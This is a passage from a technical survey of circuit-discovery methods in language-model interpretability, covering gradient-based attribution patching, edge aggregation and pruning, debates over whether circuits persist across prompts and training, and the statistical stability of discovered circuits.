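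|Δf₁| > |Δf₂| exactly when |score(y₁)| > |score(y₂)|

Conductance satisfies this because adding up gradient times movement along the whole path gives the change in f_b, so a branch's conductance is Δf_b. Integrated gradients does not satisfy it.

For integrated gradients, one counterexample is enough. Let x run from 0 to 3. In the first branch, y₁ rises by 1/3, then by 1, then by 1/3, and f₁ rises along with it except in the middle stretch, where it stays flat. So Δf₁ = 2/3. The second branch has y₂ rising by 3 and f₂ rising a third as fast, so Δf₂ = 1. Integrated gradients multiplies y₁'s total movement of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9, more than the second branch's score of 1. (The paper prints these scores as 10/3 and 3, having dropped a factor of 1/3 from both, but the order is the same.)

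The theorem covers only branches that add up, such as the components' direct contributions to the logit difference, and not inputs that a later component combines in some other way. Let F = y₁y₂ + 0.8y₃, with all three inputs rising steadily from 0 to 1. Corrupting y₁ alone lowers F by 1.0, and corrupting y₃ alone lowers it by 0.8, so patching ranks y₁ above y₃. Conductance ranks them the other way, because it gives y₁ and y₂ 0.5 each and y₃ 0.8. It splits the credit for the joint effect between y₁ and y₂, so its scores add up to the total change of 1.8, whereas patching counts the joint effect twice.

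This may partly explain why CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's, although the edges CEAP finds vary less between prompt samples.

### Repairs that keep a single gradient

Interpolation needs several passes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep EAP's budget of two forward passes and one backward pass but change the backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

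RelP score = (z − z′) · ρ

To compute ρ, the backward pass treats some of the model's nonlinear parts as constants: the attention weights, the normalisation scale, and the factor by which an activation function multiplies its input. In the tanh example, the output can be written as a times tanh(3a)/a. Holding the second factor at its clean value of 0.995 gives a score of 0.995, which matches the true effect only because a is 0 on the corrupted prompt. If a went from 0.5 to 1, the true effect would be 0.09 but the score would be 0.50.

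On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, RelP's scores for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with real patching, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. The gains were largest for MLP blocks and the residual stream. However, because RelP holds attention weights constant, its scores leave out a component's effect on where later heads attend, and the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work by changing where later heads attend.

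Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the ordinary gradient and add a term for curvature:

effect ≈ ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of M's second derivatives. The size of the second term relative to the first also works as a warning. If the ratio is close to 1 or above it, the original estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. In the tanh example the ratio at the clean end is about 3, so an analyst would know not to trust the score of 0.03. The corrected score is still only 0.12, because the curve bends far more sharply further along. Splitting the change into five smaller ones and correcting each gives 0.98. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this five-step version cut the error by up to 82%.

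Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. An analyst therefore can't tell from the component alone which scores are wrong.

### From scores to a circuit

Gradient methods score every edge on every prompt, but the analyst still has to turn these scores into a circuit. The same is true of feature circuits, whose nodes are learned directions in the model's activations instead of attention heads and MLP blocks.

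The first step is usually to average each edge's score over the prompts. An edge that scores +2 on half of them and −2 on the other half averages to 0 and drops out, even though it matters on every prompt. Prompts that elicit the behaviour strongly also count for more, because averaging the scores amounts to scoring the summed metric.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of prompts from the same task. The scores of 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, and 6.5% in a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, were positive on some samples and negative on others. They then kept only edges whose confidence interval, estimated by resampling the prompts, was clearly on one side of zero. On their validation data, this filter improved a measure that rewards strong task performance in all six combinations of model and task.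 It improved a measure that rewards matching the full model in only two of the six, so a filter that makes the list of edges more consistent can make the circuit a worse match to the model.

Most methods also add up an edge's scores over all the tokens in the prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show two ways this goes wrong. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so an edge that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of 0. And an edge with a small effect at every token can outrank an edge with a large effect at one. They measured each problem on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges with and without the step that causes it. For cancellation, the top 1% of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.1%, against 3.9% when they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data. For the second problem,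 the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their alternative gives each component a separate node at every token. This requires edges between tokens, which exist only inside attention heads. To score one, they recompute the output of head h with a single query, key or value vector taken from the corrupted prompt. If z_h is the head's clean output and z*_h the recomputed one, the score is

(z_h − z*_h) · ∇M

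with the gradient taken at the head's output. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

Prompts of different lengths don't line up token by token, so Haklay and colleagues divide them into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and the method adds up the scores within each span. A language model can write and apply the labels, and circuits based on its labels were about as faithful as those based on human labels. Token positions matter when comparing circuits, because a head can act at a different token after an update while a circuit that doesn't record positions looks unchanged.

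The analyst then chooses how many edges to keep and whether to rank them by signed or absolute score. Ranking by signed score gives a circuit that does the task better but leaves out components such as the negative name movers, which are part of how the model behaves. Ranking by absolute score keeps them, but Nikankin and colleagues found that it can include so many negative edges that the circuit becomes less faithful. They tried reserving a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges, but the best share differed between models and tasks.

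Finally, the edges have to connect. Hanna and colleagues remove every component with no incoming or no outgoing edge in the circuit, and repeat until none remain. Suppose the analyst wants three edges, and these are the highest scores in the model:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| input → A | 0.9 |
| B → output | 0.8 |
| C → output | 0.5 |
| input → C | 0.4 |
| A → B | 0.2 |

Taking the top three gives input → A, B → output and C → output. No two of these edges join end to end, so pruning removes them all. Hanna and colleagues instead use a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far. It picks B → output, C → output and input → C. Pruning then removes B, which has no incoming edge, and leaves the path through C. Nikankin and colleagues also tried integer linear programming, which looks for the connected set of edges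 with the highest total score. Here that is the path through A and B, with a total of 1.9. From the same five scores, the three methods produce an empty circuit and two paths that share no edges.

In their experiments, integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but the resulting circuits were only slightly more faithful. They take this as a sign that the scores still don't closely match the edges' true importance, which would limit how much a better search can help.

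Pruning removes edges from a circuit without changing what it computes, because a component with only corrupted inputs produces its corrupted output anyway, and a component with no outgoing edges affects nothing. On subject-verb agreement, pruning removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. At a target of 1,000 edges, it left 807 edges in EAP's circuit and 916 in EAP-IG's, so two circuits built to the same target size can differ in size by more than 100 edges.

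## Three views of what persists

Researchers who compare circuits across prompts, datasets or versions of a model often find differences but disagree about what they mean. Some think the same algorithm runs on different parts of the model. Others think the model has several ways of doing a task and uses one or another depending on the prompt's wording. Others suspect that much of the difference comes from the procedure that extracts the circuit.

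### The algorithm outlasts its parts

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions, and the predictions don't depend on which head in a layer performs a given function. Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer would leave every output unchanged. So there is little reason to expect a function to stay in one head indefinitely, but good reason to expect the model to keep performing it as long as the predictions depend on it.

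Tigges and colleagues report this pattern in Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI released with checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). Heads that copied names stopped doing so partway through training, other heads took over, and the models stayed good at IOI. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the steps of the algorithm (detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, copy the other one) persist once the circuit has formed. They argue that, because larger models use much the same steps, research on a small, fully trained model can inform work on bigger models and longer training runs. They caution that their tasks were easy enough for small models, all their models came from one family, and harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

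The idea predates this work and is known as the universality hypothesis, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) summarizes as "similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits". In a 2020 essay on image-recognition networks, which Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

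Tigges and colleagues need only the weaker form, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as convergence on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if models encode them differently. The best-known counterexample involves modular addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on the same data learned entirely different circuits for it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* counters that the networks' internal representations share the same geometry, so the circuits may have more in common than they seemed to. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) raises a more direct problem because it covers language models and IOI itself. Several models do the task about equally well, but the class of head that matters most differs between them, which is a bigger change than a new head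 taking over the same role.

Two other papers apply the persistence view to reworded prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes attention heads that produce the same outputs whether the prompt gives an instruction or a list of examples. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that paraphrases share a core computation. Their method averages the gradients over paraphrases, keeps the directions that recur and treats the rest as noise. But if a model handled the paraphrases in two different ways, averaging would blend the two into a single ranking, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the paraphrases share a computation.

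### The path depends on the wording

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different templates activate different circuits for the same task. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, a complete "task circuit" may be unattainable. A developer who edits a known circuit to change how a model does the task therefore can't be sure how the edit will affect the model on untested wordings.

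They trace the problem to the word "task", which is a human category. IOI looks like one task because a person can solve every prompt with one procedure. A model could learn that procedure, but it may instead learn something like a program with branches that handles template A one way and template B another. They regard this as redundancy that a more intelligent model would compress away. They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This gives researchers something to measure, though it makes "one circuit per task" true by definition. The open question is then how many of these tasks a human-defined task contains.

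Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion without patching, so the choice of corrupted prompt can't explain it. Their method uses a single run of the model to trace the signals that make each head attend where it does. The circuits they traced for individual IOI prompts fell into groups by prompt format. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 attended to the right name in both orders of the two names, but the signals that directed it there depended on whether that name came first or second.

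The usual procedure can hide such differences. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that it averages the scores over all prompts and returns only one circuit. Suppose that half of the prompts use path P and the other half use path Q. Both paths get decent average scores and enter the circuit, which then reproduces the model's behaviour on every prompt. A single circuit can therefore be highly faithful even when the prompts use two different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues confirmed this by mixing prompts from two tasks, and they propose grouping prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits.

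### A circuit is an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, start from what a published circuit claims. Patching can measure exactly the effect S(e, x, x′) of an edge e on one clean prompt x with its corrupted version x′. But a circuit is a claim about all prompts of some kind, so the quantity of interest is the average

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)]

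over every pair the researcher could have drawn. A real dataset gives only a sample average Ŝₑ, and the circuit is then

C = A(Ŝ, Λ)

where A is the procedure that selects edges and Λ stands for its settings, such as the cutoff. Selection can turn a small error into a visible difference. If the cutoff is 0.50 and an edge's true average is 0.51, one dataset will include the edge and the next may not, and pruning may then remove other edges that connected through it. A circuit without a measure of this error is like an opinion poll without a margin of error. Méloux and colleagues recommend redrawing the dataset many times, repeating the whole procedure, and reporting how much the circuits differ. They suggest that researchers might eventually report a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single one.

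More prompts reduce sampling error, but they can't single out one circuit if several would fit even with unlimited data. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. If all you know is that x + y = 10, measuring the sum again will never tell you x. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity. They count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, and found many circuits that reproduced the output perfectly and many consistent interpretations of a single circuit. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and searched for where each fitted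 in the network, more than one fitted perfectly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit that contains only A, with B fixed at 0, always gives the right output. So does a circuit that contains only B, and so does one that contains both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats the two alike can break it. A stricter test can. Suppose the circuit must also predict what happens when a researcher forces one node to 0 while X = 1:

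| | Output with no change | Output with A forced to 0 | Output with B forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network throughout. Whether an explanation is identifiable therefore depends on the standard it has to meet, and researchers can sometimes get a unique answer by setting a stricter standard.

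Language models are far too large for anyone to check every circuit. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks were toys, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that it doesn't have to. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that different sets of edges end up adding to nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change the model's answer. The proof shows that rival circuits exist, but not that discovery methods often find them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) searches real models and often finds rival circuits behind uncertain answers, but less often behind confident ones.

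Non-identifiability also matters for the evidence from Pythia. Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI algorithm at the end of training and then checked whether earlier checkpoints used it. This check can show that the known algorithm fits, but it can't rule out others. However, they also measured how much of the effect at each step ran through the expected heads, and a larger share leaves less room for a different algorithm.

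Having several valid explanations may be harmless. Méloux and colleagues note that if the goal is only to predict or control a model, any explanation that achieves this is enough, and that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities. Evaluators have more reason to worry, because two circuits that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on an untested one.

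### What each view predicts

| | Reworded prompt | Resampled dataset | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm persists | Same steps, perhaps through different heads | Same steps, though the edges may vary | Heads change jobs but the steps remain |
| The path depends on the wording | A different path, if the model handles the new wording differently | Little change, if the mix of templates stays the same | Researchers must compare paths template by template |
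| The circuit is an estimate | A different circuit, but wording is the cause only if resampling changes it less | A different circuit from an unchanged model | A difference matters only if it exceeds that between two runs on the same model |

Some of these entries extend the arguments to cases their proponents did not study. Tigges and colleagues followed models through training, and both Franco and colleagues and Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared wordings, but none of them did both.

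### What it takes to share a mechanism

Trott asks when a finding about one model applies to another. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language version of the argument, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in a small Pythia model track which adjectives go with which noun. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the finding can carry over to a retrained model only if the researcher restates it in terms of what the heads do or another of Trott's points of comparison, such as depth or relations to other heads.

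The IOI example shows how far the views are compatible. "Head 9.9 copies the remaining name" is a claim about one model. "Some late head copies the remaining name" is about function and depth, and could hold in many models. "Some late head copies the remaining name because S-inhibition heads steer it there" adds a relation to other components. Tigges and colleagues find that both function and relations largely survive training. Franco and colleagues find that changing the name order preserves the function but alters some of the relations. These findings are consistent, and the remaining disagreement is partly over whether to call the result one algorithm or two.

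Sun and Toneva explain why there is no neutral answer. By their definition, a circuit is a trivial interpretation of itself, and at that level of detail almost any change counts as a new mechanism. At the other extreme, the description "the model outputs the right name" remains true after any change that leaves the model accurate. So a claim that an algorithm persists can be wrong, and therefore informative, only if the researcher fixes the level of description before making the comparison.

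Trott also suggests that the mechanisms likely to generalise are those that deal directly with tokens and help predict the next one, rather than those that researchers define by human concepts. Induction heads are of the first kind, and they appear in models of many sizes at similar points in training. This fits with Wu, Tonin and Cevher's criticism of human-defined tasks. General-purpose heads may well persist while the ways a model combines them for a particular task vary.

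Trott considers the objection that automated tools could find the circuits afresh in every new model, making a theory of generalisation unnecessary. He answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the results differ. A second answer follows from Méloux and colleagues' argument that repeated searches can return different circuits even when the model hasn't changed.

### Where the views part

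Five questions separate the three views:

- How much of the variation is measurement error? Wu, Tonin and Cevher think that better scoring can reduce the changes that come from resampling, but not those that come from rewording. Méloux and colleagues find that an edge's effect varies between prompts even when they measure it exactly, so better scoring can remove only part of the variation.
- Does wording change the path? To find out, researchers have to compare the difference between two wordings with the difference between two samples of the same wording.
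- Do different paths compute different things? Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that discovery methods draw from an "equivalence class" of circuits that do the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable.
- Which unit should researchers count? Heads may stay the same while edges or signals change. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that a circuit may have a stable "functional core" with a changing periphery, which the unweighted Jaccard index would miss.
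- What does training change? *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models of computer code and reports that they devote circuits to the same concepts but differ in where and how they process them. With only two models, it can't separate the effects of training data, architecture and random starting weights. Continued training, fine-tuning and retraining from scratch may each affect a path differently.

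## How much variation comes from the measurement

Researchers can attribute a change in a path to rewording the prompt or further training only if the change is larger than the variation they see when they repeat the search on the same model and task.

Méloux and colleagues measured this baseline in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a Meta model with about a billion parameters) and the version of it that Meta tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than.

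### Repeating the search on an unchanged model

They first measured single edges, patching every edge on every prompt in GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than, so these measurements involved no approximation. A typical edge's effect had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. EAP's estimates were smaller on average, but their standard deviation often exceeded their mean.

Neither figure is large enough to make a circuit unstable. Averaging over n prompts divides the standard deviation by √n, so with 100 prompts a typical edge's average would be off by about 5% under exact patching and by 10% or more under EAP. An edge that scores twice the cutoff will enter the circuit almost every time, and only edges near the cutoff will sometimes be included and sometimes left out.

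Méloux and colleagues tested how much whole circuits change by repeating the EAP-IG search on datasets that they varied in three ways. For the bootstrap, they resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets, each of which repeated some prompts and left out about 37%. They also generated fresh datasets of the same kind and, for IOI and greater-than, paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. It also gives the circuit error under the bootstrap, meaning the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

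| Model and task | Edges in one EAP-IG circuit | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Llama, IOI | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama, greater-than | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Llama, agreement | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
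| Llama Instruct, greater-than | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Llama Instruct, agreement | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |

The average index is 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on fresh datasets and 0.799 under paraphrase. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement meets this threshold, and its circuit has a single edge. After pruning, a one-edge circuit can only connect the input directly to the output, so its perfect score can't show whether the search reliably finds the important heads and MLP blocks. Without this combination, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

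The bootstrap gives a much lower index than fresh datasets do, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a fresh dataset. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with the sample while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But the Llama circuits for IOI disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and on only 15% with fresh datasets, so the two sets of prompts probably differ by more than chance. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject-verb agreement. On the five combinations that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. I would be wary of concluding from this that rewording matters less than resampling.

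### Small circuits and an insensitive error measure

Many of these circuits are tiny. In the instruction-tuned Llama model they had between 3 and 33 edges, depending on the settings of the search. If two circuits have k edges each and differ in s of them, the index is

(k − s) / (k + s)

If two 7-edge circuits differ in one edge, their overlap is 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the proposed threshold of 0.8. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 only if they differ in at most one edge in nine. A 900-edge circuit could therefore swap 100 edges and get the same score as a 9-edge circuit that swaps one.

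Circuit error can be the same for circuits with mostly different edges. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven versions of the search, and five gave an error of 0.69. One of the five found the median circuit, which they used as the reference for comparing all seven. The other four circuits had 3 to 12 edges and shared only one or two with the reference. Because the error was the same despite these differences, 0.69 is probably close to the error of a circuit with no edges.

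Even a circuit with a low error may not capture the behaviour. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a 5-edge circuit and a 20-edge circuit had errors of 0.10 and 0.11 but shared only one edge. Some of the measured instability may therefore come from circuits that never captured the behaviour.

The index of 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI is perhaps the most useful single figure. It corresponds to two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges. That is much more overlap than the Llama figures suggest, but about one edge in five still changes when only the sample changes.

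### Changing the settings

The seven versions of the search differed in how they estimated an edge's effect, how they combined its scores across prompts, and what values they assigned to edges outside the circuit. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the median circuit came from EAP-IG with summed scores and average activations on the outside edges. Switching to median scores and patching the outside edges from the corrupted prompt cut the index to 0.086.

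The sizes of the circuits explain part of this. The median circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, so the index could not have been higher than 10/28, or 0.36. The actual index of 0.086 means that they shared three edges. When Méloux and colleagues changed only the patching, they got 16 edges and an index of 0.571. This is exactly 16/28, so the larger circuit contains all 16 edges, and the index is below 1 only because the circuits differ in size. The switch from the sum to the median seems to cause most of the disagreement that size doesn't explain.

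Méloux and colleagues also varied everything at once for greater-than in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Together these used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, or 1.4%, so the searches were far from random. About half of the 464 edges appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and four appeared in more than 80%:

- MLP block 10 to the output
- MLP block 9 to MLP block 10
- head 9.9 to the output
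- MLP block 3 to MLP block 4

This fits their suggestion of a stable core with a changing periphery. However, these four edges don't form a path from the input to the output. If they are the core, the path connecting them still depends on the settings.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the strength, and the index was most erratic at around 0.2. Some change is expected because a stronger corruption tests the model differently, but a researcher who reports only one strength can't tell which edges depend on it.

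All of these circuits came from EAP and related methods. Méloux and colleagues expect other methods to have similar problems, because nearly all of them average scores over a finite dataset and then apply a cutoff.

### What better scoring can fix

CEAP, the conductance method, targets the instability that comes from estimating each edge's effect. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, used each to search for a circuit, and compared the six pairs of circuits at every circuit size. They tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues, one template at a time because changing the template changes the circuit. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more.

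This comparison avoids the problem of tiny circuits, since some of the circuits had thousands of edges, and it holds the number of edges roughly equal within each pair. But it uses only four subsamples, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher did not test the Llama models, so their result doesn't show whether CEAP would raise Méloux and colleagues' average of 0.561. The researcher needs more prompts to reduce the variation that remains even under exact patching. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 cuts the sampling error of every average by a factor of about three.

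### Keeping only the edges that win most votes

A different approach is to leave the scoring alone and drop the edges that come and go. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrapped this idea around existing search methods:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability p, and search the remaining prompts for a circuit.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge gets in.
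3. Keep an edge if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, reject it if its share is reliably below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out.

The method comes with a guarantee about edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. Suppose someone replaces r prompts. The chance that a random subsample contains none of them is pʳ, and in those cases the edits make no difference. They can therefore shift an edge's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives

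r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.90, which allows 9 edits. With 9 edits, pʳ is 0.63, so an edge with 90% of the votes would still have at least 53%.

They word their theorem more strongly than this, claiming that an edge that passed the threshold would pass it again on the edited dataset. The proof shows only that the edge would keep a majority. An edge that fell from 91% to 54% would lose its certificate and drop out of the circuit, and an edge the method had abstained on could pass the threshold after the edits. So the guarantee covers the majority verdict on each certified edge, but a researcher who reran the whole procedure could still get a somewhat different circuit.

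The larger guarantees also depend on very small subsamples. Each language dataset had 100 prompts. With p = 0.95, a subsample keeps about 5 of them. With p = 0.99, which Anani and colleagues used for greater-than, it keeps one on average and none at all 37% of the time. A guarantee can cover 50 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts because each search uses so few prompts that most edits fall outside its subsample. The edges selected this way are roughly those that matter on almost any single prompt, which may be a good definition of a core.

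The certified circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's and worked as well. In GPT-2 small, both kinds produced the right next word on every test prompt of the same type as the originals, but the certified circuits needed 13% of the edges rather than 30% for IOI, and 1% rather than 4% for greater-than. On a harder version of IOI with distracting clauses, the certified circuit was right on 91 of 100 prompts and the EAP-IG circuit on 85. Anani and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy for each task.

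Their direct tests of stability used image classifiers. When they ran the procedure 40 times with different random deletions, the circuits for the same image class had a mean index of 0.973. All 40 runs started from the same images, so this result shows that 1,000 subsamples are enough to settle the vote, but it is little evidence of how the circuits would change with new images. They also repeated the search on shifted image datasets, such as objects in unusual settings, and the certified circuits generally overlapped more than uncertified ones. The same test on paraphrased prompts in a language model would be useful.

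Certification was also fast. On an image model it took about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search, because the program scored each image once, saved the scores and repeated only the averaging and selection. Researchers who use EAP could save the scores for each prompt in the same way, so computing time is a poor reason to publish a circuit without a bootstrap.

### Proofs that a circuit matches the model

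*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) offers a stricter guarantee about a different property, how closely a circuit's outputs match the full network's. It uses neural network verification, in which software proves that a network's output stays within given bounds for every input in a continuous region. The method feeds the same input to the circuit and the full network and uses the verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ. It starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds. A second version proves that the match holds for every value the removed components could take within a region, instead of for one chosen corruption.

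The tests used small image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits and one for traffic signs. Depending on the dataset, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found in the usual way, by checking sample inputs, stayed within the tolerance across the whole region. All the provable circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. On one dataset of small photographs they averaged 19 components instead of 16, but each search took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. Verifiers can't yet handle large models, so this kind of proof isn't available for a modern language model.

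Even if it were, it would not settle which circuit is right. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals x₂. One component passes x₂ on. Two others compute x₁ and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1", and applying the same exactly-one rule to their outputs also gives x₂. The first component alone and the pair both match the network on every input, and neither circuit has a spare part, since each member of the pair needs the other. Yet the two circuits share no components. Requiring the smallest circuit would pick the single component here, though that rule doesn't always give a unique answer.

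### Searching without a corrupted prompt

Zhang and colleagues' method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, needs no corrupted prompt, so it avoids the variation that comes from choosing one. It uses the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights. Averaging this gradient over n paraphrases reduces effects specific to one wording by a factor of roughly √n.

The method then applies a singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, to the attention heads of one layer or to its MLP weights. It keeps enough directions to cover 95% of the variation. A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer point the same way across prompts and the head contributes a large share of the main directions.

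The rankings did about as well as those of the EAP family, or better, on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the top ten heads all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. These results measure the quality of the rankings, but not whether a new set of prompts and paraphrases would produce the same ones. The method ranks heads and MLP weights but doesn't score the edges between them, so it can't by itself identify which path a signal takes.

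### Why faithfulness varies between prompts

Even if the search returns the same edges every time, the resulting circuit can match the model well on one prompt and badly on the next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that circuits that looked faithful on average were often far off on individual prompts. The extreme values remained when Wu, Tonin and Cevher searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, which rules out the explanation that averaged edge scores suit some prompts better than others.

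Their explanation is arithmetical. Let Q be the change in the model's score between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and Q_c the same change for the circuit. They measure unfaithfulness as

|Q − Q_c| / |Q|

so that 0 is a perfect match. Suppose the score is the probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. On one prompt Q is 0.40 and the circuit misses by 0.04, so its unfaithfulness is 0.1. On another, Q is 0.01 and the circuit misses by 0.02, which gives 2.0. The second miss is half the size of the first, but it looks twenty times as bad because the model hardly showed the behaviour on that prompt.

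The real cases are more extreme. For one subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 when the circuit was allowed more edges. Across prompts, the extreme ratios occurred where Q was close to zero, while the undivided gap |Q − Q_c| tended to be larger where Q was large, as one would expect if small denominators caused the extreme ratios.

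The denominator doesn't quite explain everything, because circuits of the same size also capture a smaller share of the total edge scores on weak prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that when the behaviour is stronger, the top few edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. These trends held for most templates of the three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with some exceptions on greater-than.

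They recommend adding up the gaps over all prompts and dividing by the summed behaviour, so that weak prompts have little influence. In the example above, this gives 0.06/0.41, or 0.15, whereas averaging the two ratios gives 1.05. However, the pooled figure keeps the signs of the gaps, so a circuit that overshoots by 0.1 on half of the prompts and undershoots by 0.1 on the other half gets a perfect score. Reporting the typical size of the undivided gap alongside the pooled figure would reveal these errors.

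Wu, Tonin and Cevher call the variation "largely benign", which seems right as a judgement about circuits. But it matters more when a circuit is used to predict the model's answers. If the model scores one answer 0.01 above another, a circuit whose estimate of that gap is off by 0.02 can predict the wrong answer.

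## Whether rewording a task changes the path

A search that averages over many prompts returns one circuit, even if the model has several ways of doing the task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher searched for a separate circuit on each prompt and compared the circuits to find out whether wording matters.

### A circuit for every prompt

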